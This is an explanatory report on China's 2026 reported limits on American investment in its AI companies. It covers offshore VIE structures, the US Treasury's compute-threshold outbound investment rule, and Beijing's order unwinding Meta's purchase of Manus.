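# China's 2026 restriction on American investment in its AI companies

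## How American money reached Chinese AI companies

On 24 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* that Chinese agencies, including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), had told several private technology firms to refuse US-origin capital unless the government explicitly approved it. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the firms included Moonshot AI and StepFun, which both build large language models, and that regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In May the NDRC said that it had never required technology companies to refuse foreign investment. The text of the April instructions has never been published, and no public document establishes what changed that month or for which companies.

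The NDRC, China's state planning agency, is involved in most economic policy. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) oversees export controls and helps review foreign deals. Either body can issue formal rules, but Chinese regulators can also tell a few companies what they want without publishing anything, a practice usually called window guidance. A company has reason to comply if it expects to need the same regulator's goodwill later, for example for a stock market listing.

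### Rounds, funds and limited partners

A young company raises money in funding rounds by creating new shares and selling them to investors. In January 2026, for example, Moonshot raised $700 million at a valuation of $10 billion, including the new money, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng, 2026), a note from the data firm PitchBook. The investors therefore got about 7% of the company. Rounds range from small early "seed" investments to late ones of hundreds of millions of dollars, and they continue until the company lists on a stock exchange, is bought or fails.

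In a secondary share sale, an early investor or an employee sells existing shares to somebody else, and the company receives no money. The company may still have to approve the transfer. One of Bloomberg's sources said that regulators did not want ByteDance to approve such sales to American investors without the government's consent.

Most foreign money in Chinese start-ups has come through professionally managed funds. Lysenko (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described the normal form, a partnership registered in a tax haven. The general partner, a firm such as Sequoia Capital of California, picks the companies and earns fees, part of them tied to performance. The limited partners put in money and stay passive. For the American firms active in China these were often university endowments, pension funds and family offices, as the House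 Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP's Investors* (2024) set out after examining five of them. (The committee was arguing for tighter American restrictions, and its report reads that way, but it had the firms' own records to work from.)

American money can thus reach a Chinese company through a fund that isn't considered American. Lysenko noted that Chinese managers such as Hillhouse Capital and Primavera Capital had invested billions of dollars from foreign limited partners in start-ups. HongShan is harder to classify. It was Sequoia's Chinese arm until Sequoia split it off in 2023, and American investors were still its largest single source of capital that year, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. *Examining US Investments in China* (Navas and Gao, 2023) records that CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, committed $48 million to two HongShan funds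 in 2022. Nobody outside the regulators and the companies can say whether an investment from HongShan counts as US-origin capital, because the term has no public definition.

A fund's currency is not a reliable guide to whether its investors are American. Investors in China sort venture funds into dollar funds and renminbi funds. Dollar funds were larger and sought out internet and AI companies that needed a lot of cash early. Renminbi funds, whose limited partners include local governments, mostly preferred slower, steadier businesses. But Navas and Gao point out that some managers raise dollars with hardly any American limited partners, because a dollar fund makes it easier to bring in overseas investors later. The House committee also found that some renminbi funds have raised money from Americans, though Sequoia told the committee that its own Chinese renminbi funds had not.

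Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all took money from American and other foreign venture investors in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when China had barely begun to write rules for venture capital. The Californian firms Sequoia and GGV Capital set up in China in 2005. Fast growth and a market that could absorb very large sums attracted American institutions. Chinese fund managers liked American limited partners because they cared only about financial returns, while a provincial government that invested might also want a factory. By Navas and Gao's count, commitments by American limited partners to Chinese venture funds peaked at 107 in 2018 and had fallen to 31 by 2022.

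### The offshore holding company

The early foreign investors did not, as a rule, buy shares in a mainland Chinese company. When the Japanese group SoftBank put $20 million into Alibaba in 2000, it bought into a holding company abroad, because the rules on the mainland made a direct purchase prohibitively difficult. The structure that grew out of such deals became standard. Winston & Strawn's *Understanding China's Variable Interest Entities*, a law firm's guide, sets out how founders build it:

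1. Each founder sets up a company in the British Virgin Islands.
2. Those companies become the first shareholders of a new company in the Cayman Islands. This is the offshore holding company, and foreign investors buy their shares here.
3. The Cayman company sets up a subsidiary in Hong Kong, for the sake of the tax treatment of money leaving the mainland.
4. The Hong Kong company sets up a wholly foreign-owned subsidiary in mainland China, and the investors' money flows down to it.
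5. That subsidiary signs contracts with the founders and with the mainland company that actually runs the business.

The contracts in the last step substitute for ownership. *U.S.-Listed Companies Operating Chinese Businesses Through a VIE Structure*, a bulletin from the SEC, the American securities regulator, lists the usual ones. Powers of attorney let the subsidiary exercise the founders' votes in the operating company. Under a pledge agreement, the founders put up their shares as security, and an exclusive services agreement lets the subsidiary collect the operating company's profits as fees. Accountants call the operating company a variable interest entity (VIE), a business that another company controls by means other than ordinary share ownership. They include its results in the Cayman company's accounts, so the whole chain looks like one firm to an investor reading them.

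Why go to this trouble? The first reason was the law. China restricts or forbids foreign ownership in a number of industries, telecommunications among them, and internet companies ran into these limits early. Sina, a web portal, made the first prominent use of the contracts for its listing on Nasdaq in 2000, according to Financier Worldwide's *VIE structure*. With the contracts in place, foreigners owned a Cayman company, Chinese founders owned the licensed business, and on paper nobody had broken the ownership rule. (Where an industry is open to foreigners, the mainland subsidiary can run the business itself and the contracts are unnecessary. The offshore company is still useful.)

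Dollar investors also wanted shares they could sell. A venture fund eventually has to return cash to its limited partners, and for much of this period the best way to do so was to list the companies it had backed in New York or Hong Kong. Foreign venture firms profited from these listings at a time when domestic ones had little access to any stock market. A Cayman company could also take on new shareholders in each funding round without a change of registration in China, as Winston & Strawn explain.

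The investors' claim on the business depends entirely on the contracts. The SEC warns that the Chinese government has never approved the structure and could declare the contracts illegal at any time. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring and, in the same guidelines, barred foreign investment in education companies through VIEs. But it tolerated the arrangement in most of the technology industry for more than two decades. By April 2026 it was becoming less tolerant, and StepFun was already dismantling its offshore entities, according to Bloomberg's sources.

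### Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance

Moonshot, founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi chatbot and the language models behind it. In February 2024 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba led the round, and HongShan joined it. After raising $700 million in January 2026, Moonshot was seeking up to $1 billion more by March, Bloomberg reported, at a valuation of about $18 billion, about seven times that of February 2024.

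StepFun, a Shanghai company also founded in 2023, builds models that handle images, sound and video as well as text. Its backers before 2026 included Tencent, the Chinese venture firm Qiming and a state investment company owned by the city. It raised another large round in January 2026, which Tng puts at $567 million and Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, puts at $717 million. Lazarus attributes the January rounds of both StepFun and Moonshot to government entities and state-backed corporations.

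ByteDance, founded in 2012, is China's most valuable start-up. Besides TikTok, it runs Doubao, one of the country's most popular AI chatbots. It grew up during the boom in American venture capital. Sequoia alone invested more than $1 billion, according to the House committee, and the investment firms Susquehanna and General Atlantic are also long-standing American shareholders. Moonshot and StepFun needed cash, so a rule on funding rounds would affect them, but Bloomberg considered it unclear whether ByteDance would want new money from outside investors. That helps to explain why the reported limits on ByteDance concern secondary sales, in which existing shareholders such as these American firms sell their shares.

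### How large the American share was

The most careful estimate for AI comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It examined 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies during the boom years of 2015 to 2021 and found American investors in 401 of them, or 17%. Those deals were much bigger than average, accounting for $40.2 billion, or 37%, of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in those years.

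CSET's 37% figure counts the whole value of any round with an American investor, because several investors usually share a round and few disclose how much each put in. Americans therefore supplied less than 37% of the money, but how much less is unknown. The same problem affects nearly every figure on the subject and partly explains why they differ so much. For venture investment in all Chinese industries in 2022, Navas and Gao count $14.5 billion of deals with American participation, while S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) gives $8.26 billion. Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* (2023) gives $1.3 billion, presumably because the research firm tries to count only the American part.

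Two PitchBook notes allow a rough yearly comparison for AI alone. The totals come from Tng, and the deals with an American investor come from Navas and Gao. The notes are almost three years apart and may define "AI" differently, so the last column is only approximate.

| Year | All Chinese AI venture deals ($bn) | Deals with an American investor ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17.9 | 7.6 | 42% |
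| 2019 | 10.6 | 2.8 | 26% |
| 2020 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 60% |
| 2021 | 23.3 | 8.5 | 36% |
| 2022 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 21% |

These ratios are close to CSET's 37% but far above Tng's estimate that deals with any foreign investor made up only 9% to 10% of Chinese AI deal value at their peak between 2018 and 2021. Both notes come from the same company, and the most likely reason for the gap is that they classify firms like Sequoia's former Chinese arm differently. Navas and Gao count firms with an American parent as American. If Tng counts those firms' Chinese offices as domestic, the estimate leaves out much of the American investment. Neither note traces the funds' money back to the pensions and endowments that supplied it.

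American investment fell after 2021 whichever definition is used. American participation in Chinese AI deals dropped by more than two thirds in a single year, and totaled about $0.3 billion in the first half of 2023. According to figures from the data firm Dealroom, reported by China Innovation Watch, American investors provided over 20% of funding for Chinese start-ups of all kinds in 2017 and 2018, and under 2% in early 2025.

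Some of this was political. Beijing's campaign against its big internet companies from 2020 made overseas listings risky, and Washington moved towards the rule that has banned some American investments in Chinese AI outright since January 2025. But Chinese investors were pulling back too. Start-ups in China had raised $26 billion by September 2024, down more than 82% from the 2021 peak, according to Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024), and renminbi funds shrank along with dollar ones. The state filled part of the gap in AI. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, by Tng's count.

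Foreign investors took part in deals worth 7.1% of Chinese AI venture investment in 2025, a partial recovery from 3.7% in 2023. Tng gives no separate American figure. In December, Jones and Qu (2025) reported in *U.S. investors are going big on China AI despite concerns in Congress* that venture firms based in China were raising new dollar funds to invest in AI. The foreign share then appears to have jumped to 21.6% between January and 12 April 2026. That figure calls for some caution because it amounts to just under $2 billion, and a single round can be that large (Rokid, a maker of smart glasses, raised $2 billion in January). Even so, the share was higher than at any point in the boom, less than two weeks before Bloomberg published its report.

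## American limits on investing in Chinese AI

By early 2026, the United States already restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) bans some investments in Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum companies and requires investors to report others. President Biden ordered the rule in August 2023, the Treasury published the final text in November 2024, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. It left a good deal of AI investment legal, probably including investment in Moonshot. American export controls on chips are a separate policy.

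The Treasury reasoned that American investors give a start-up standing as well as money, help its managers, and introduce it to recruits, customers and further investors. The Treasury wanted to keep those benefits from companies whose technology could serve China's military or intelligence services. That explains much of what the rule doesn't cover, since someone who buys a few listed shares provides no such help.

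### Who and what the rule covers

The rule applies to all "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies and funds organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States.

An American firm cannot escape by registering its fund in the Cayman Islands. If the firm is the fund's general partner or investment adviser, it must take all reasonable steps to stop the fund from making a banned investment, and it must report any notifiable one. HongShan has presumably been outside this provision since it separated from Sequoia. But an American citizen with executive responsibilities at a foreign firm like HongShan may not approve a deal that the rule would forbid to Americans. (The way out is recusal: the American takes no part in the negotiations, the paperwork or the decision.)

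The rule applies only if the company receiving the investment is Chinese and active in one of the listed technologies. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, main place of business or registration is in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. The offshore holding company of a Chinese start-up would normally qualify, because its managers run it from China. Even if they run it from elsewhere, the rule extends to a foreign company that has a stake in or contractual power over a Chinese AI developer and gets most of its revenue or profit from the developer or incurs most of its spending through it. Because contractual power counts, the rule also covers companies with a VIE structure.

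The most common transaction the rule covers is a purchase of shares. It treats new and existing shares alike, so the same restrictions apply to an American who buys ByteDance stock from an employee and one who joins a funding round. The rule also covers convertible debt, loans that carry a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors, joint ventures, and setting up a new AI business in China. It does not cover sales, and American shareholders who bought into a Chinese company before 2025 may keep or sell their shares.

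Investors are responsible for what they knew and for what they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". In practice, they have to ask the company how it trained its models, and it is wise to put the answer in the contract. The Treasury treats evasive replies as a warning sign.

### The computing thresholds

For AI, the rule depends mainly on how much computation went into training a company's models. The unit is a single arithmetical operation, such as one multiplication:

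- If the company develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Americans may not invest.
- If its largest model took more than 10²³ operations but no more than 10²⁵, they may invest but must notify the Treasury.
- At 10²³ or below, they need do nothing, unless the model's purpose brings it under the rule.

The rule bans investment in a company whose AI system is intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, whatever the system's size. It requires notification, also regardless of size, if the company intends its system for cybersecurity or for controlling robots. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the ban starts at 10²⁴ computing operations. If the company is on one of several American blacklists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List, a deal that would otherwise only require notification is banned.

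An investor who only has to notify the government doesn't need its permission, can file the online form up to 30 days after completing the deal, and may receive only an electronic acknowledgement. China's April instructions were stricter in this respect, if Bloomberg's sources described them correctly, because they required a company to get government approval before taking the money.

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, shows how the thresholds work. By Moonshot's published figures, the model has about 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It uses only 32 billion of them, the "active" parameters, to process any one token (a word or a piece of one). Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. A standard approximation allows six operations per active parameter per token, two for making a prediction and four for working out how to correct it:

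6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

The computing power used to train K2 was about 30 times the notification threshold and 30% of the threshold for a ban. If K2 was Moonshot's largest model at the time, and no blacklist or military purpose was involved, an American fund could buy shares in Moonshot and notify the Treasury afterwards.

The estimate leaves out the further training that followed the main run, but that training would have had to use more than twice as much computation as the main run to push the total past 10²⁵. The formula should count only the active parameters, because the inactive ones aren't used to process a given token. Counting all 1 trillion parameters would wrongly give about 9 × 10²⁵, well into the banned range.

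A successor could cross the threshold fairly easily, though. A model with 32 billion active parameters would reach it after training on 52 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion after only about 17 trillion. The test applies to each purchase separately, so an American fund could legally invest in one funding round and be barred from the next.

### Limited partners and listed shares

The rule is lenient towards limited partners. A university endowment that invests in an American venture fund has no duties under the rule, because the fund is a US person and has to comply. If the fund is foreign, the endowment's investment can be a covered transaction only if the endowment knew the fund was likely to invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology, and the fund then made a type of deal that the rule covers.

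Even then, the endowment is exempt if it committed no more than $2 million, or if the fund has promised in a binding contract not to use the endowment's money for such deals. The fund may still invest its other partners' money in AI companies.

Commitments from before 2025 are exempt too, and venture funds draw on them over several years. In 2026 HongShan could therefore draw some of the money that CalPERS, the Californian pension fund, promised it in 2022 and invest it in an AI company without putting CalPERS in breach, provided the commitment was already binding.

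Listed shares are exempt whatever the company's computing power. Americans may buy them on any stock exchange, in any currency, as long as they don't get rights, such as a board seat, beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. So if a company is above the 10²⁵ threshold, an American fund may not buy its shares in a private round but may buy them on the exchange once the company has listed in Hong Kong.

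US Treasury counts give a rough idea of how much investment went on under the rule. In PitchBook data for about 2021 to 2023, the department found that 180 American investors made around 318 investments in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies, or 106 a year. It considered this a lower bound and tripled the yearly figure to estimate the rule's costs. The Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or 57 a year.

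The notifications leave out exempt deals and any that investors failed to report, and American investment in China had been falling for years before the rule took effect, so these figures do not measure the rule's effect. But venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals all filed notifications, which shows that private American money was still going into Chinese chips and AI, so there was still investment for Beijing to restrict.

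### The Benchmark inquiry

In the spring of 2025 the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent and that Meta later agreed to buy. Benchmark did not notify the Treasury. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reports that, after other American investors criticised the deal in public, the Treasury asked Benchmark whether the rule covered the investment and, if not, why not.

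Several law firms had advised Benchmark that the rule did not apply. They argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds products on other companies' models. Its agent ran on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, though Manus had fine-tuned some of them (trained them a little further for its own purposes).

The rule's text gives this argument some support. It defines AI systems broadly enough to include an application built on somebody else's model. But under the rule, a company "develops" such an application only if it does something like designing or substantively modifying the underlying model, and it is hard to say whether Manus's fine-tuning went that far. The rule exempts fine-tuning a model for strictly internal, non-commercial use, but that would not help a company building a product for customers.

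The lawyers also concluded that Manus was not a Chinese company. Its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it kept its data outside China on Western companies' servers. This argument seems weaker. A Cayman registration does not help if managers run the business from China, and the location of the data is not among the rule's criteria. The Treasury would need to know where management made decisions, who owned the company, and where it earned its revenue and incurred its costs.

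Semafor noted at the time that enforcement of the rule had rarely been tested. At least for a while, a start-up with Chinese roots could take a large American investment based on a legal opinion, without anyone notifying the US government.

### The statute and the October 2026 proposal

The original programme rested on a presidential order under emergency powers, so a later president could have withdrawn it. On 18 December 2025 Congress wrote it into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The Treasury's announcement of the resulting regulations, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), lists the act's five sectors: AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. Congress also extended the restrictions to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

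The act directed the Treasury to write new regulations, and the old ones stayed in force in the meantime. The computing thresholds therefore still applied when Bloomberg reported the instructions in April 2026.

The Treasury's proposal, published on 22 October 2026, would abolish the thresholds. It would bar Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. (The proposal uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".) The ban would cover Moonshot whatever the size of its models, as well as a start-up that trains only small ones. The proposal would also ban many biotechnology investments, along with any otherwise notifiable investment in a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

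*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, Associated Press, 2026) reports that purchases of listed stock would remain legal and that the rule would apply to investments above $50,000. *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (Inside BCI, 2026) found no exemption for small direct investments, at least in the brain-computer interface industry. The difference hardly matters for funding rounds of hundreds of millions of dollars.

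Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) called the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for an administration that had mostly been relaxed about technology controls. The prohibitions are not yet law. The Treasury is accepting comments until 7 December 2026 and must then issue a final rule. Ryan Majerus, a former American trade official, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal was only the first step in a fairly long process.

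MOFCOM objected two days after the proposal came out. Its spokesperson expressed "grave concern" and "firm opposition", according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026), and said that the rules were discriminatory and ran counter to the consensus between the two countries' presidents. The spokesperson said China reserved the right to take corresponding measures, but did not specify them. The ministry also argued that limiting American investment would hurt American firms and that investing in China meant investing in the future.

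MOFCOM's reported remarks seem to conflict with reports that Chinese regulators had told AI companies six months earlier, in April, to turn away American money. The two positions are consistent if Beijing wants American capital in general but wants to decide which AI companies may take it. That is an inference, and the remarks as reported did not mention the April instructions.

In June 2026 some American AI share offerings also excluded Chinese investors. The US outbound rule did not require this, since it applies only to American investment abroad.

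### Deals that face both governments

The US outbound rule applies to the investor and the April instructions reportedly apply to the Chinese company, so a deal must comply with both. A fund that meets the Treasury's requirements may still find that the company cannot accept its money. The table applies the American rule as it stood in early December 2026 and assumes Bloomberg's account of the April instructions is accurate. If the Treasury adopts its October proposal, the notifiable deal in the first row will become illegal.

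| Deal | US outbound rule | April instructions, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| An American fund buys new shares in Moonshot, whose largest model is between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations | Legal, with notice to the Treasury | Needs Chinese government approval |
| The same purchase after Moonshot trains a model above 10²⁵ | Banned | Needs approval, but the American ban already stops the deal |
| An American fund buys existing ByteDance shares from an employee | Notifiable or banned, depending mainly on ByteDance's largest model | Needs approval |
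| An American endowment commits $10 million to a foreign fund, which then invests in Moonshot | Exempt if the fund has promised not to use the endowment's money for such deals; otherwise treated like a direct purchase | Unclear, because US-origin capital has no public definition |
| An American buys shares of a Chinese AI company on the Hong Kong exchange | Exempt, if the buyer gets only ordinary minority rights | No reported restriction |

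## The sale of Manus to Meta and Beijing's response

Bloomberg's sources traced the April instructions to Meta's purchase of Manus, the start-up whose American funding had already interested the US Treasury. During 2025 Manus moved its staff from China to Singapore and then sold itself to Meta. No Chinese agency reviewed the move or the sale beforehand.

### From Beijing to Singapore

Engineers at Butterfly Effect Technology, a Beijing company, built the early version of Manus. The company dates from April 2022, and its founder, Xiao Hong, still owned 28% of it in early 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese disputes lawyer's study of the case. A Singaporean company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023. Offshore companies like this were standard, so setting one up was not in itself a sign that the founders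 meant to leave China.

Manus is an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks without guidance at each step. It opened to invited users in March 2025. In promotional footage described by Asia Times, it screened ten résumés and looked for a New York property within a set budget. According to The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal*, admirers called the launch a "second DeepSeek moment", a reference to the Chinese lab whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry that January.

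Benchmark's $75 million round came a month later. According to press reports, the round valued the company at $500 million, which would give its investors a combined stake of at most 15%. A Benchmark partner joined the board.

In June and July Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. According to Chinese media accounts collected by Asia Times, the company cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40 core members and relocated them. It also cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website, according to the same accounts. Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) links the move to American pressure. By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annualised revenue of more than $100 million.

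On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which most reports put at about $2 billion and some at $2.5 billion. Even the lower figure was four times the value Benchmark's group had put on Manus eight months earlier. Some later accounts call the acquisition "proposed", but Chinese officials had to reverse a finished deal. Caixin Global reported that it was completed in late December, and by April Meta had built Manus into some of its own tools, as Ren noted in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora’s Box Manus Opened* (2026).

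### The investigation and the order

Cui Fan, a Chinese expert on trade law, was among the first to call for an investigation, on a personal blog. On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM said it would work with other departments to assess whether the acquisition complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. Officials wanted to know whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore, the Financial Times reported. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, a commentary published that day, China might not penalise Manus in the end, because the company seemed to have left the country completely.

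In March the Financial Times reported that Xiao and a second founder, Ji Yichao, could not leave China. Asia Times reported that the restriction followed a meeting with the NDRC in Beijing. The Wall Street Journal, however, reported that officials had advised the two to stay for the time being but had not imposed a formal exit ban. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Even without a formal ban, the founders may have had little choice but to stay, because the advice came from the people investigating their company.

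On 27 April, three days after Bloomberg reported the April instructions, the NDRC announced the outcome. Xinhua's English version, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), reports that the office that runs China's security review of foreign investment decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The announcement was one sentence long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

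The only legal ground given in that sentence is that the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations". The American law firm O'Melveny inferred from the choice of office that the authorities had relied mainly on the security review measures. *The Manus Decision* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, called the decision the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

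The announcement left China's basis for jurisdiction over an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one as unclear as before, as Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) noted the next day. The best clue is the word "project", which both O'Melveny and Chambers take to mean that officials were looking beyond the Singaporean company to the business that had grown up in China. Chambers adds that Chinese law covers investments foreigners make "indirectly", which could provide the legal connection, but offers this as a reconstruction. According to MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026), Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution.

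### Undoing the deal

Meta shut Manus and its staff out of Meta's internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus also needed a buyer, and in May it was considering raising about $1 billion from outside investors to buy itself back, Bloomberg's sources said, as reported by Deng in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. By June its early backers, including Tencent, HongShan (also known as HSG) and the Chinese venture firm ZhenFund, were planning to pay Meta $2 billion for the company. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) adds that Manus was thinking of turning itself into a joint venture incorporated in China.

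The separation reached users in August. Manus told some of them that it would delete whatever data they had generated since 29 December, the day of the sale, though they could back it up first and restore it afterwards, according to Zhang (2026), in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*. On 1 September the company announced that it was independent again, under its original founders. 晓静 (2026), in *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司*, a report for Tencent's news service, pointed out that the announcement did not cover the new ownership structure, the financing, or how Manus and Meta had divided the intellectual property. (Tencent is itself an investor in Manus.)

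On 8 October Manus's parent company said it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund joined, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The company did not disclose its valuation. It had reportedly sought a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay, and it planned to hire in China and abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

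The founders have their company back, and it has money. It is much less clear whether the technology has come back. Meta's engineers had about five months with it, and deleting files does not remove what they learned. Chambers doubts that anyone can cleanly separate AI teams and systems after a merger.

The October round also leaves Beijing's view of American investment unclear. The named investors include HongShan but not Benchmark. HongShan has American limited partners, but it may have invested through a renminbi fund that has none.

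### The case for blocking the sale

Manus alarmed officials by moving its headquarters, core staff and technology out of China before Meta appeared. A security review normally looks at a foreign buyer and a Chinese target, but by then there was little left in China to review. Commentators call this approach "Singapore-washing". Zhu Youping, a researcher at the NDRC's State Information Center, told Chinese media that Meta would have gained 100% control and that neither company had declared the deal to regulators. In Zhu's view, Manus had used Chinese resources to build something valuable and then profited from it through an offshore structure to avoid oversight.

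The founders may have had other motives. They moved within months of taking Benchmark's money, when a company with American investors had good reason to look less Chinese to Washington. Even Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, accepted that "U.S. factors" played a part, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*.

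The security argument begins with what the buyer of an AI company gets. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, argued that the sensitive asset is the capacity to do research: the scientists and engineers, their know-how, and their access to computing power. A company that sells a finished product abroad can go on to make a better one, unless it has also sold its whole research team. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, a lawyer's analysis from the Beijing firm JunHe, suggested that officials also saw a gain for the United States at China's expense, since the buyer was one of America's largest technology companies. Chambers added that such a buyer might even want the start-up mainly to remove a future competitor.

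Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under MOFCOM, warned on CCTV that if regulators let the deal stand, more companies might copy Manus and profit at the expense of national security. Founders would be tempted because Manus went from launch to a $2 billion sale in less than ten months. If successful Chinese AI companies routinely sold themselves this way, China would train the engineers and provide the early market, and American companies would own the results. The argument has supporters outside the Chinese state, including Ren, a Bloomberg columnist, who thought Xi Jinping was right to close the Pandora's box that Manus had opened.

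The stronger half of the case is the fear that other companies would imitate Manus. Manus's agent ran on other companies' models, so Meta was not acquiring a leading Chinese language model. Zhou Mi conceded that agents had come to seem less novel, and Chambers finds no public evidence that Manus's technology was on China's list of controlled exports. But the developers of China's best models were also watching, and a successful sale would have shown them a way to leave China.

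### The risk that founders leave earlier

Blocking such sales may push founders to leave China earlier. If Chinese regulators judge a company by where its technology and team come from, moving abroad may work only if founders do it before they build either. China would have a much weaker claim to a company that hired its first engineer and developed its technology in Singapore. It would then lose such companies from the start, along with the jobs and taxes that Manus provided in its first years.

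Several analysts came close to making this objection. In January Geopolitechs described MOFCOM as trying to stop the outflow of technology without frightening away companies and talent. In *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026), Bloomberg Law expected the order to have a chilling effect on the Chinese AI industry. Ren supported the order but reported that it had shocked venture investors, and compared it to Beijing's 2020 decision to halt the $34 billion listing of the financial company Ant Group, the start of a crackdown that lasted years.

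Zhou at JunHe advises founders and investors to consider from the outset where to do research, who will own the intellectual property, and whether key staff will be able to move. Zhou does not recommend leaving China, but a founder who hopes to sell to a foreign company could reasonably read this advice as a reason to start the company elsewhere.

An AI company that starts outside China, however, gives up the advantages Chambers lists for young companies there: plenty of data, relatively cheap engineers, good infrastructure and cheap electricity. Moving a team out of China has also become harder, because outbound investment rules in force since July 2026 forbid companies to transfer restricted technology by sending staff abroad, according to The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal*.

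Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore read the order as a signal that Beijing would act to prevent the loss of talent, technology, data and capital, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). MicoMind, another Chinese AI start-up, seems to have heeded such signals. Kam reports that it distanced itself from American businesses after officials warned founders in March about transferring talent.

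But MicoMind already had a business in China to protect, and the objection is mainly about people who have not yet founded a company. If they go abroad, there will be no deal to block and probably no news report. The deterrent effect is so far easier to observe than the departures, and the evidence can't yet show which is larger.

### From a takeover to minority stakes

According to Bloomberg's sources, the limits on American capital "stem from" the Manus purchase. The timing fits. Regulators spoke to the companies in the weeks before 24 April, while the investigation was under way, and the NDRC reportedly led both efforts. (The order to undo the deal came later, so it cannot have been the cause.)

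But it isn't obvious why a takeover should lead to limits on funding rounds. Meta got all of Manus, including its engineers and the power to decide where they worked. A fund that buys 5% of Moonshot gets shares and some information, while the engineers stay in Beijing and use the fund's money to develop Chinese models. China seems to gain from that kind of investment.

In a commentary on 30 April, Yuyuan Tantian drew the same distinction. It called "actual control" the red line and assured companies that financing would not be affected if they respected it. But regulators told Moonshot and StepFun to turn down minority investors, which they would have had little reason to do if control were their only concern.

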